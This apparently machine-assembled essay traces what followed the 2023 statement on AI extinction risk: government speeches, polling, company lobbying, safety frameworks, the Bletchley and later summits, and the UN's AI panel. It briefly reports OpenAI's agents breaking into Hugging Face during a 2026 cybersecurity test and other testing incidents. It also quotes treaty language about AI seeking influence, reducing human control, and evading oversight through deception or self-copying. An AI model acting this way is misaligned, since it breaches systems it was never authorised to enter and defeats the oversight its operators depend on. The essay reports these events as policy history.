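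In Washington, a reporter asked whether President Biden agreed that AI posed an extinction risk comparable to nuclear war and pandemics. Jean-Pierre did not laugh this time, but she did not answer the question either. She said that companies must make sure their products are safe before releasing them, and she described the statement as a letter "from Elon Musk and CEOs" (Rev, 2023). Musk had signed the March letter but not the sentence, and most of the sentence's signatories were not chief executives.

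Press accounts from the next day differ. The Guardian's *UK should play leading role on global AI guidelines* (2023) described Sunak as rapidly shifting his position and planning to tell Biden that Britain should become a hub for international AI regulation. Hayward (2023), in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, described the government as still "keenly light touch" and committed to the "pro-innovation" approach it had announced in March. Both accounts seem correct, since a government can offer to host international talks on AI rules without writing any for its own companies.

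On 1 June Biden told graduating Air Force cadets that he had met eight leading AI scientists in the Oval Office, and that some were very worried AI could overtake human thinking. John Kirby, a spokesman for the National Security Council, had already told reporters at the previous White House briefing that the government took the dangers "extremely seriously", Fox News reported. Four days after the speech, in The Irish Times' *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023), Matt Clifford, who was advising Sunak on the taskforce, warned that AI could be behind advances that "kill many humans" within two years. He wanted AI producers regulated globally.

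Sunak then flew to Washington, and on 7 June his government announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety that autumn. According to Silicon UK's *UK To Host First Global Safety Summit For AI*, the summit was meant to get countries, companies and researchers to agree on ways to evaluate and monitor the most significant risks. City AM's *Sunak in DC* quotes Sunak on AI's "incredible potential" and the need to develop it safely, which any minister could have said at any time that year. Later in June the government appointed the investor Ian Hogarth to lead the taskforce. He would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, according to the UK Government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. In April Hogarth had published an essay in the *Financial Times* arguing that companies should slow their race to build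 "God-like" AI.

### Two speeches with the same quotation

On 13 September, in *2023 State of the Union Address*, Ursula von der Leyen (2023) read the sentence to the European Parliament word for word and attributed it to hundreds of leading developers, academics and experts. She then called for the EU to adopt its AI Act as soon as possible and for a global panel on AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate science for governments. The only new measure she announced in this part of the speech was to let AI start-ups train their models on Europe's public supercomputers. That may be good policy, but it helps more companies to build AI, so it was an odd measure to announce two minutes after warning of extinction.

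On 26 October Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, quoted the same sentence in full at the Royal Society in London, just after describing the possible loss of human control over AI as an unlikely but extreme case. He then told people not to lose sleep over the risk and said that some experts thought it would never happen. But he argued that leaders must act when so many of the biggest developers of a technology warn about it themselves. He announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models and, for the summit the following week, proposed an expert panel also inspired by the climate panel. The government published its own analysis of AI risks the same day, including an assessment by the intelligence agencies.

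Sunak refused to "rush to regulate", which he called a point of principle. Within six weeks, one leader had used the sentence to press for faster passage of a binding law, and Sunak had used it in a speech that put legislation off. Neither misused it, because the sentence does not mention laws and anyone who agrees with it can use it to support whatever policy they already prefer.

Sunak's argument relied on the signatures of company heads, which critics considered the least trustworthy on the list because they thought the heads had signed out of self-interest. He did not say that leaders must act because Hinton and Bengio were worried, although the two had a better claim to be disinterested. He may have thought that the public would find it harder to dismiss a warning from someone who makes the product. A list with only professors on it might have persuaded careful readers more but been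 less useful in a speech.

### What the sentence can take credit for

The sentence could not have caused several of these events, because they were decided before it was published. The government had announced the taskforce in March and funded it in April. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, so von der Leyen was quoting the sentence in support of an existing bill. The meeting between Sunak and Biden had also been arranged already, since the White House announced it on the morning of 30 May.

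The meeting of 24 May took place before the sentence came out, so publication cannot explain why Sunak and his guests talked about existential threats. But all three guests signed the sentence, and the organisers must have been gathering at least some of their names in May. The company heads may have just agreed to sign when they arrived in Downing Street. If so, the private conversation and the public sentence both came from the same people's worry, and neither should be treated as the cause of the other.

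Whether leaders took up the wording is much easier to settle. Two of them read the whole sentence aloud and said where it came from. Jean-Pierre, by contrast, was evidently repeating the White House's own wording when she told reporters on 30 May that "we must first mitigate its risk". The phrase resembles "mitigating the risk of extinction", but the White House had used nearly the same words in a fact sheet on 4 May, issued before a meeting with company heads.

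The main testimony comes from Sunak himself, who said in October that the developers' warnings obliged him to act. This counts for something, because he could have chosen many other justifications. But he had already hired the advisers, invited the guests and founded the taskforce, and a politician in that position will naturally look for the most impressive authority that supports him. Sanchez Graells (2023), in *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation*, wrote a week after the statement was published that "recent claims" of an existential threat "seem to have jolted" Sunak into action. He was judging from outside, and "recent claims" covers much more than one sentence. Stronger evidence would come from an official who could say what the government intended on 29 May and how its plans had changed by 7 June.

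Other events could also explain why governments acted. People had been talking about AI since ChatGPT came out the previous November, and OpenAI had released the much more capable GPT-4 in March. Hinton left Google at the start of May and spent the following weeks giving interviews about the danger. The G7 leaders had discussed AI in Hiroshima ten days before the sentence appeared. The three company heads had spent an afternoon with Sunak, which probably influenced him more than a long list of signatures would. Sunak also had an economic motive, which he stated openly when he told the Royal Society that making Britain a leader in safe AI would bring jobs and investment.

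The summit seems a fair test of whether the sentence influenced governments, but it gives no clear answer. The announcement came eight days after the sentence, which is suspiciously quick if the sentence was the cause. Governments do not usually decide on a world summit, clear it with an ally and draft the press notice in a week. European parliamentarians had asked for one in April, and Sunak was already talking about international leadership on 24 May. More probably, London was discussing the idea by the end of May, and the headlines about extinction made it easier to approve and to win Washington's support. That would be a real contribution, even if the original motive came from elsewhere, but it would be almost impossible to see from outside.

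The sentence is more likely to have affected what the £100 million was for. In April the government described the money as an investment in infrastructure and procurement. In October Sunak described it as "more funding for AI safety than any other country in the world". The taskforce's direction did change, since it became the basis of the AI Safety Institute, and most of that change happened after 30 May. However, the account of the 24 May meeting already described the taskforce as advancing "approaches to AI safety" as well as improving public services. Hogarth's appointment can explain much of the rest of the change, and he had formed his views before the sentence existed. At most, the evidence suggests that the sentence may have sped up a change already under way.

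The sentence did not bring new money on the scale of a "global priority". The new £100 million that Sunak announced in October was for using AI to find treatments for diseases. He also mentioned almost £1 billion for a supercomputer and £2.5 billion for quantum computers. Safety got a tenth as much as the supercomputer, and the government had committed that money before anyone signed the statement. On the five-step scale, the sentence clearly reached the official agenda (step 2) and probably made a new institution somewhat easier to justify (step 3). None of the spending or legislation of those months (step 4) can be traced to it.

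### The sentence as a survey question

A statement might also influence governments indirectly, by changing what voters think. On 2 and 3 June 2023, starting three days after this statement was published, the research group Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 American adults about it, using its exact wording. The group recruited people online and weighted their answers by age, sex, race, income, education, party and state to represent the US adult population.

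An estimated 59% of Americans agreed with the sentence and 26% disagreed. When the question was worded in terms of support instead of agreement, 58% supported the sentence and 22% opposed it. Every age group had a majority in favour, although people aged 18 to 24 were the most sceptical.

These numbers are less impressive alongside the survey's other answers. Respondents also estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The mean answer was 26%, but a minority of very high answers pulled it up. The median was 15%, the most common answer was about 1%, and about 13% of people would have said exactly zero. Many people therefore agreed that the risk should be a global priority even though they thought it was small. That is reasonable, since a 1% chance of everyone dying is worth a lot of effort to prevent. But it may also mean that people will agree with almost any sentence recommending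 that somebody reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

The researchers had asked about daily worry in April too, so they could check whether it had changed. The share of people who did not worry at all about AI's negative effects fell from 27% to 24%, and the share who worried a fair amount rose from 21% to 24%. Across all the answers, they calculated a 52% chance that a random person from the June survey would be more worried than a random person from the April one, where 50% would mean no change. The margin of uncertainty included no meaningful change. Hinton's resignation and the 24 May meeting also fell between the two surveys, so even the two-point difference can't all be attributed to the sentence. Three days is, however, a short time for a warning to change how much people worry.

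Comparing the two surveys' results on the likelihood of extinction from AI would be misleading, because the questions had different formats. In April people chose from a list of verbal options, and 66% of Americans called extinction "not at all likely". In June they had to name a percentage, and the median was 15%. People who would tick "not at all likely" may well write 5 or 10 in an empty box, so the difference shows how much question format matters and is not evidence that the statement had an effect.

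A follow-up survey, Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, asked people why they rejected the sentence. The most common theme was that other problems should come first, so some of the disagreement was about the word "priority" and not the danger. Another 23.4% of the answers rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, although some of these people thought it posed other risks. About 9% said AI would remain under human control.

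Later polls found similar agreement with the sentence. The AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, commissioned a YouGov survey in which 70% of American voters agreed with an almost verbatim version of it, according to the Benton Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI*. The survey also found that 72% wanted AI development to slow down and 8% wanted it to speed up. An advocacy group chooses its questions with a purpose, but the 70% figure is not far from the one Rethink Priorities found.

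Most Americans accept the sentence, which places AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but they rank AI below both when pollsters make them choose. In a review of American polls, AI Impacts found that fewer than 1% of people named AI as the most important political issue, and that people were more concerned about nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. A politician can therefore quote the sentence and do nothing more about it without offending or losing many voters. Rethink Priorities also warned in June 2023 that people who support the sentence may not support particular policies for acting on it.

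### Krueger's later verdict

One signer has written that the statement had a large and lasting positive effect, and that talks to officials and business leaders almost always include a slide with the sentence and a selection of the names. This account of how the sentence gets used is believable, because someone with twenty minutes to persuade a sceptical official will find it helpful to show that Hinton, Bengio and three company heads agreed on something. But it isn't evidence of what the officials did after the talk.

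Krueger's own assessment is more mixed. He told the Canadian committee that 2023 had been a "watershed moment", but also that the world was still not taking the steps needed to reduce the risk. He thinks the success of ChatGPT made AI companies so powerful that they became harder to regulate. If he is right, the event that made governments willing to listen also strengthened the companies they would have to restrain. Krueger started the statement and so has a reason to exaggerate what it achieved, which gives some weight to his admission that governments haven't done enough. But he now runs Evitable, a nonprofit that tries to help society confront the risks of AI, and campaigners have an incentive to say that more needs to be done.

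Krueger's demands have changed much more than his opinion of the danger. *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (Krueger, 2026) replaces the 2023 sentence's "a global priority" with "an overriding priority", which leaves much less room for other priorities. He asked the Canadian committee for immediate international action to slow or pause AI development, and said that one way to do it would be to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. Few of the company heads who signed his sentence in 2023 would endorse these demands.

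## What the AI companies did after their leaders signed

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic could act on the statement they signed without waiting for a government, because they decide what their companies train and release. By the end of 2023 OpenAI had released GPT-4 Turbo, Anthropic had released Claude 2 and Google had released its first Gemini models. These releases broke no promise, because the statement did not contain one. The leaders' sincerity is easier to judge from what they did when acting on the risk would have required a sacrifice, for example when a legislature proposed binding rules for their companies or when one of their own promises became inconvenient.

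### Lobbying on binding law

On 16 May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems and be able to take the licence away. Later that month he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the EU's AI Act, a threat he soon withdrew.

*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), published in June, described documents that TIME had obtained through freedom of information requests. OpenAI had sent European officials a seven-page paper arguing that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not count as "high risk", a category with strict duties on transparency and human oversight. OpenAI also wanted lawmakers to drop an amendment that would have put systems in that category if people could mistake their output for human work. The text that the European Parliament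 approved that month left out the amendment and gave "foundation models" their own, lighter duties. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights. OpenAI replied that it had commented on the draft at the request of policymakers.

OpenAI sent the paper in September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT and eight months before the sentence Altman signed, so the paper doesn't show that he signed the sentence and then lobbied against it. Some of OpenAI's requests also had little to do with extinction. It didn't want the rules to treat software that drafts job descriptions as high risk, and it wanted to be able to update its systems quickly for safety reasons without waiting for officials. But the sentence was mainly about general-purpose models, which OpenAI wanted to keep out of the strictest category.

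California provides a better test, because its bills came after the sentence. SB 1047, the 2024 bill on catastrophic risk that Governor Newsom vetoed, would have required developers of models costing more than $100 million to train to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. OpenAI and Google opposed it. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's author that it would slow innovation and that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic first asked for amendments, including one to reduce the state's power to penalise a company before any harm had occurred. After legislators made many of the changes, Amodei told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he was not certain.

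SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, is milder. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, a document that explains how they will manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic was the only one of the three companies to endorse it before it passed. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

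The companies split in much the same way over federal law. In March 2025 OpenAI and Google each asked the White House to support overriding state rules on the most capable models. When Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that summer, Amodei argued against it in the *New York Times* and proposed a federal transparency requirement instead. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a campaign group that supports AI regulation, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was helping to fund a rival group that wants lighter, uniform national rules.

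This is some evidence that Amodei meant what he signed, because the other two companies had the same chances to support these laws. However, SB 53 requires something Anthropic had been doing voluntarily since 2023, so the law was less of a burden on Anthropic than on a company starting from nothing. OpenAI's preference for federal rules is less reassuring because Congress was not close to passing any.

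OpenAI's position seemed to be shifting at the end of 2026. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an article on the news site ai-today.org, summarised a post in which Altman and Brockman proposed that every laboratory should have to show that its safeguards work before it passes each of a series of agreed limits. This is far more specific than the sentence Altman signed in 2023. But the post does not specify the limits or how a laboratory would pass the first check, and laboratories are most likely to disagree about those details.

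### Promises to the White House and at Seoul

Seven weeks after the sentence appeared, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces them in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The companies promised to test systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to share information about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. These promises are much closer to operational commitments than the sentence is, because they specify who will act and roughly how. But they have no deadlines or budgets. *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), an Associated Press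 report published by PBS, points out that they also don't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* tested whether the sixteen companies that eventually signed had kept these promises. Its four researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. A company got a point for each indicator it had published evidence of meeting by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored 83.3%, Anthropic 80.0% and Google 76.7%. The average was 53.3%, and Apple came last with 13.3%.

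These scores are respectable for promises that nobody enforced, but they say little about whether the promises changed anything. Every company got the point for reporting what its models can do, which is also how companies sell models. The researchers had no record of what the companies would have done without the commitments, and they recommend that future signers publish reports that would help to show this. The scores could also be too low, because the companies had mostly not promised to publish evidence and may have had good reasons not to. Model weight security had the lowest average, 17%, and a company that described its defences in detail would be helping thieves. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but only the lower figure fits the scores it reports for individual companies.)

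Even these promises were often too vague to check. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator and disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 scores. For instance, the companies had "commit[ted] generally" to protecting children. Meta got the point for this promise because it works with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse.

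The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 and four more joined later, were more precise. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and the company would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below them. Of the three promises, only this one could oblige a company to stop. However, each company sets its own thresholds and may change its approach if it publicly explains why.

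Because the promise to publish had a deadline, outsiders could check it. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, found that ten of the original sixteen signatories had failed to fulfil every part of the commitment, according to the press release *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* in Journal of Cyber Policy. Twelve of the twenty companies eventually published frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* recorded that six published nothing, while IBM only summarised its existing practices and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

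OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the twelve, but all three published their first frameworks before the Seoul summit, Anthropic as early as September 2023. The Seoul promise therefore can't have caused those frameworks, although it may well have prompted some of the others. All three frameworks came after the 2023 statement, so the company heads' worry about extinction may have motivated both the frameworks and the signatures.

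*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the promises in the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, drawn mostly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The table shows its results beside the White House scores.

| Company | White House promises with public evidence of action | Strength of the company's own safety framework |
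|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | 34% |
| Google (framework by Google DeepMind) | 76.7% | 20% |
| All companies scored | 53.3% (mean) | 18% (median) |

The first column shows how far a company seems to have done what it promised, and the second shows how much it promised, compared with what an airline or a nuclear plant would have to promise. A company can therefore do well in the first column by promising little. The standard in the second is deliberately very high for such a young industry, but a company that copied the best existing promise on each criterion would have scored 54%, so the harsh standard isn't the only reason for the low scores. The researchers work or used to work for SaferAI, a group that helped write the framework of the third-placed company, G42.

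The frameworks lost much of their credit because of weak verbs. Stelling and colleagues gave less credit for "may consider" than for "will", and most companies used the weaker wording for major decisions such as pausing development. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) suggests turning each promise into specific controls that a reviewer can inspect, because otherwise judgements about compliance depend heavily on how the reviewer interprets the text.

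The specific promises did better than the one-line statement could have, because outsiders could check whether companies kept them. The easiest one to check, publishing a framework, was also fairly easy to keep. The promise to stop would be much harder to keep, and by 2026 the company that had stated it most plainly had withdrawn it.

### Safety policies under pressure

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework, defined capability levels and the safeguards each would need. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company pledged to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as arguing that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board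 member wrote that the company no longer wanted to bind itself in advance.

The pledge had been a much better signal than Amodei's signature, because it might have stopped Anthropic from selling a model. Anthropic withdrew it when that began to look like a real possibility. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments. Anthropic did explain the change at length, as the Seoul text requires, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now provides for published risk reports and outside reviewers. But the Seoul text also commits companies not to develop a model whose risks they can't keep below their thresholds, and it makes no exception for a company whose rivals are ahead.

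Semafor adds that Amodei and Hassabis had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. They may be right. A company that stopped while the others continued would lose customers and perhaps its best researchers, and might barely reduce the risk to everyone else. But a company that believes this has more reason to support laws that also bind its rivals. Anthropic's record on such laws fits this argument reasonably well, but Google's opposition to SB 1047 and its request to override state rules do not.

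OpenAI weakened parts of its framework and later took a more drastic step than any its earlier promises had led it to take. The first version of the framework set up a team effort to look for new kinds of risk, but Stelling and colleagues found no such effort in the version they scored. In April 2025 the company added that it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous system without similar ones.

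In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, and it now monitors every internal use of its models that involves tools. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the monitoring overhead at about 20% of computing power. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that assessors from four outside organisations would work on its premises.

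This is changed conduct (step 5), and it was expensive, but the break-in explains it far better than a sentence Altman had signed three years earlier. The framework may also have contributed. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's Astra model was the first to reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity and therefore needed stronger safeguards. A company with no written threshold could have avoided saying so. However, the *Financial Times* reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing such risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

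### Admissions and promises in other people's hands

A public admission of extreme risk can be useful to a company's critics even if the company never acts on it. When Altman testified in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted a 2015 blog post in which Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, and Altman answered a question about jobs. Elon Musk quoted the same post in his February 2024 lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI to argue that Altman had claimed to share Musk's fears when they founded the company.

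Neither Blumenthal nor Musk used the 2023 sentence. It appeared two weeks too late for Blumenthal, but Musk could have used it and chose the blog post instead. His choice makes sense because the post is blunter and Altman wrote it himself, whereas hundreds of people signed the sentence. The sentence came closer to working against its signers when von der Leyen quoted it in support of the AI Act, which OpenAI had tried to soften.

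Critics can more easily challenge a company that has made a specific promise. In March 2025 Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without a report on its safety testing, and published the report only weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was honouring them. The parliamentarians could at least cite a passage about public transparency and a date on which the report was missing.

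Legislators have made some of these promises enforceable. GovAI describes company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is unclear. The fine is small for companies that spend billions of dollars on training, but it gives them a reason to promise less. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework, which Stelling and colleagues judged less comprehensive than its voluntary policy. Two months later, Anthropic dropped the pause pledge from the voluntary policy.

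## The Bletchley Declaration and the bodies set up around it

Twenty-eight countries and the EU agreed to the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. It was governments' first broad joint statement on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. The United States and China both signed. According to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, nine countries at the summit, including China, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia, did not belong to the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, the three groups where governments had already been discussing the subject.

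### What the signers recognised and promised

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) is more than a thousand words long, and most of it recognises, affirms, welcomes or notes things. It names misuse and loss of control as risks of frontier AI, describes cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of particular concern, and refers to a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm". It never mentions extinction, pandemics or nuclear war, although Sunak had read out the 2023 sentence six days earlier. The declaration therefore shows no sign of borrowing the sentence's wording, and "catastrophic" was by then too common a word to be evidence of it.

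The declaration's promises are weaker than its warnings. The signers "resolve" to intensify their cooperation, to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety and to keep talking. They will "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the specific risks of frontier AI, and each government can decide what is appropriate. "As appropriate" and "where appropriate" qualify five passages. The signers name no sum of money and no inspector, and their only deadline is 2024, when they "look forward to meeting again". The Toronto researchers who score summit promises might count the research network as a commitment, but a government could honour most of the declaration by sending a minister to the next summit.

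Britain had circulated a draft dated 16 October and hoped to settle the wording by 25 October. Milligan and Deutsch (2023) quoted enough of that draft in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* to show what changed.

| Draft of 16 October | Signed text |
|---|---|
| "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| "most dangerous capabilities" | "most significant capabilities" |
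| "AI systems may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| "potentially dangerous capabilities" | "potentially harmful capabilities" |

Britain kept the word it most wanted, "catastrophic", and the final text's "serious" is if anything stronger than the draft's "significant". But the draft had included an explanation of how people might lose control: an AI system might seek influence of its own. The signed phrase covers that possibility along with much more ordinary ones, such as a program that misreads an instruction. The word "dangerous" appears four times in the quoted parts of the draft but not in the final text.

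It is unclear which governments asked for these changes. Someone thought the words were worth editing, which is weak evidence against the view that such texts are just empty talk. But governments may care about how a text makes them look without intending to act on it.

### What the summit produced beside the declaration

On 2 November a smaller group of leaders and companies met in private and agreed on more concrete measures. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists government-led testing of new models before release, a report on the state of the science, and further summits in South Korea and France.

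The testing agreement had fewer signatories than the declaration. Out-Law News names Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea and Singapore among them, but not China. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) reports that China's vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, did attend the government leaders' meetings that day, although nobody publicly acknowledged it at the time. Nine companies agreed to give government institutes access to their models. Several developers had already promised the British taskforce priority access in June, according to TIME.

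Participants also discussed stronger measures but postponed them to later summits. Some wanted to turn voluntary commitments into law. Others suggested that governments should in some circumstances presume a model dangerous until its developer proved it safe, or that officials should test models during training.

The declaration cannot have caused the creation of the British AI Safety Institute, because Sunak had already announced the institute on 26 October, as Donelan told a House of Lords committee in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023). The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* describes it as the existing taskforce put on "a permanent footing". Matt Clifford had helped design that taskforce in the spring, on the model of Britain's vaccine taskforce. The institute's founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the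 AI Safety Institute* (2023), opens by calling the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity", so ministers were apparently reacting to a product.

The American institute is a slightly harder case. Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, announced it at Bletchley on the day of the declaration, but her department must have planned it beforehand. Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) presented the announcement as a sign that Washington did not want to cede leadership to Britain. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, took a kinder view in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He thought Britain's summit had pushed the United States into getting its own policy ready. If so, the summit helped bring about the American institute by giving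 officials a date by which they wanted something to announce. But they did not need the declaration for that, and it mentions only "relevant public sector capability", not institutes.

The scientific report depended more on other countries, because they had to nominate experts to advise on it. Britain had proposed the report in a paper sent out with the October draft, and the British science ministry then commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead it and provided the secretariat. In the declaration, governments promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, which gave Bengio something like a mandate. This is the best argument that the declaration helped one of the bodies around it. But the countries endorsed the report separately the next day, and they would probably have done so without the declaration.

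### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

Britain had wanted follow-up meetings every six months. The Seoul summit took place in May 2024, about six months after Bletchley, and companies made their Frontier AI Safety Commitments there. But the Paris summit came nine months after Seoul, and the New Delhi summit a year after Paris.

The governments' texts became more specific only once, in Seoul. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work out, in time for the Paris summit, the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe. Their examples included a model that meaningfully helps someone build a biological weapon and one that evades human oversight through deception or by copying itself. The governments had set themselves a task and a deadline, which was the closest they came to an operational commitment in the series of summits. China took part in the Seoul summit but did not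 sign.

The deadline then passed. In Paris in February 2025, about sixty signatories, including China and India, endorsed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that set no thresholds and dealt mainly with access, jobs, energy and the public interest. The United States and Britain refused to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not properly address national security. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, argues that Bletchley was unique in taking seriously, at least implicitly, the idea that leading companies might succeed in building artificial general intelligence.

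The United States and Britain rejoined the signatories in New Delhi in February 2026, and the declaration there won the widest support of the series. But it was mostly about spreading AI's benefits, and its measures were voluntary. The meetings' names also moved away from safety, from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley to the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.

China did not sign the most demanding text, and the one with the most supporters required very little. This fits the idea that vaguer texts attract more signatures, but four summits are too few to prove it, and the hosts had their own priorities. France wanted investment, and India wanted poorer countries to get a share of the technology. President Trump's return to office in January 2025 would probably have changed the American position whatever the hosts had written.

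### The institutes after the governments changed

A Conservative government founded the British institute, and Labour kept it after taking power in July 2024. In February 2025, days after refusing to sign the Paris summit statement, ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on serious threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

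The institute has since outlasted another change of prime minister. In September 2026 Andy Burnham's government made Jade Leung its vice-chair and also security adviser to a new AI taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). A month later the government promised the institute an additional £120 million, more than the original taskforce's £100 million. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the money to growing concern after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were involved in security incidents during testing. This is a budget (step 4), and the 2023 declaration isn't needed to explain it. But the institute already existed and had experienced testers when the incidents happened, which must have made the money easier to spend.

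The American institute started much smaller, with up to $10 million from Congress for its first full year. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, promised that it would no longer hold innovators back. But its staff kept testing models, and that autumn published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The institutes' international network, which grew out of the Seoul summit, also dropped "safety" from its name in late 2025.

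These institutes have changed companies' conduct (step 5) in at least some small ways. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described fixing weaknesses that British and American government testers had found in their systems. However, both companies had invited the testers in and chose what to publish about the results.

### From Bengio's report to a UN panel

Bengio's group published an interim version of the International AI Safety Report just before the Seoul summit, the first full edition in January 2025 before Paris, and the second in February 2026 before New Delhi. About a hundred experts contributed to each full edition. The summits served as deadlines, and the group kept publishing the report even as politicians lost interest in its subject.

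Sunak and von der Leyen had both wanted something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The UN now has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which came mainly from the UN's own work rather than from Bletchley. The secretary-general, António Guterres, already had an advisory body on AI by the time of the summit, and participants there welcomed its work. Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, calls the panel "the direct product" of a recommendation by that body, which governments then took up in the Global Digital Compact. Bletchley probably helped by showing that an IPCC-style report could appear on time, and by giving Bengio experience in producing one. He now co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa.

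In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel's 40 members for three years, according to the United Nations. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against. Later that month the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration. It was apparently willing to endorse a voluntary text but not to support a standing body it could not control, which suggests that American officials, at least, thought the body mattered more.

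Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the bargaining over the UN's AI panel in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The developing countries wanted governments to have a modest role in guiding the panel. Richer countries fiercely opposed any way for governments to influence it. Nearly everyone wanted to keep technology companies out, yet four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Governments could not agree on detailed rules, so they adopted a vague resolution that did not set out how the panel should decide its working methods.

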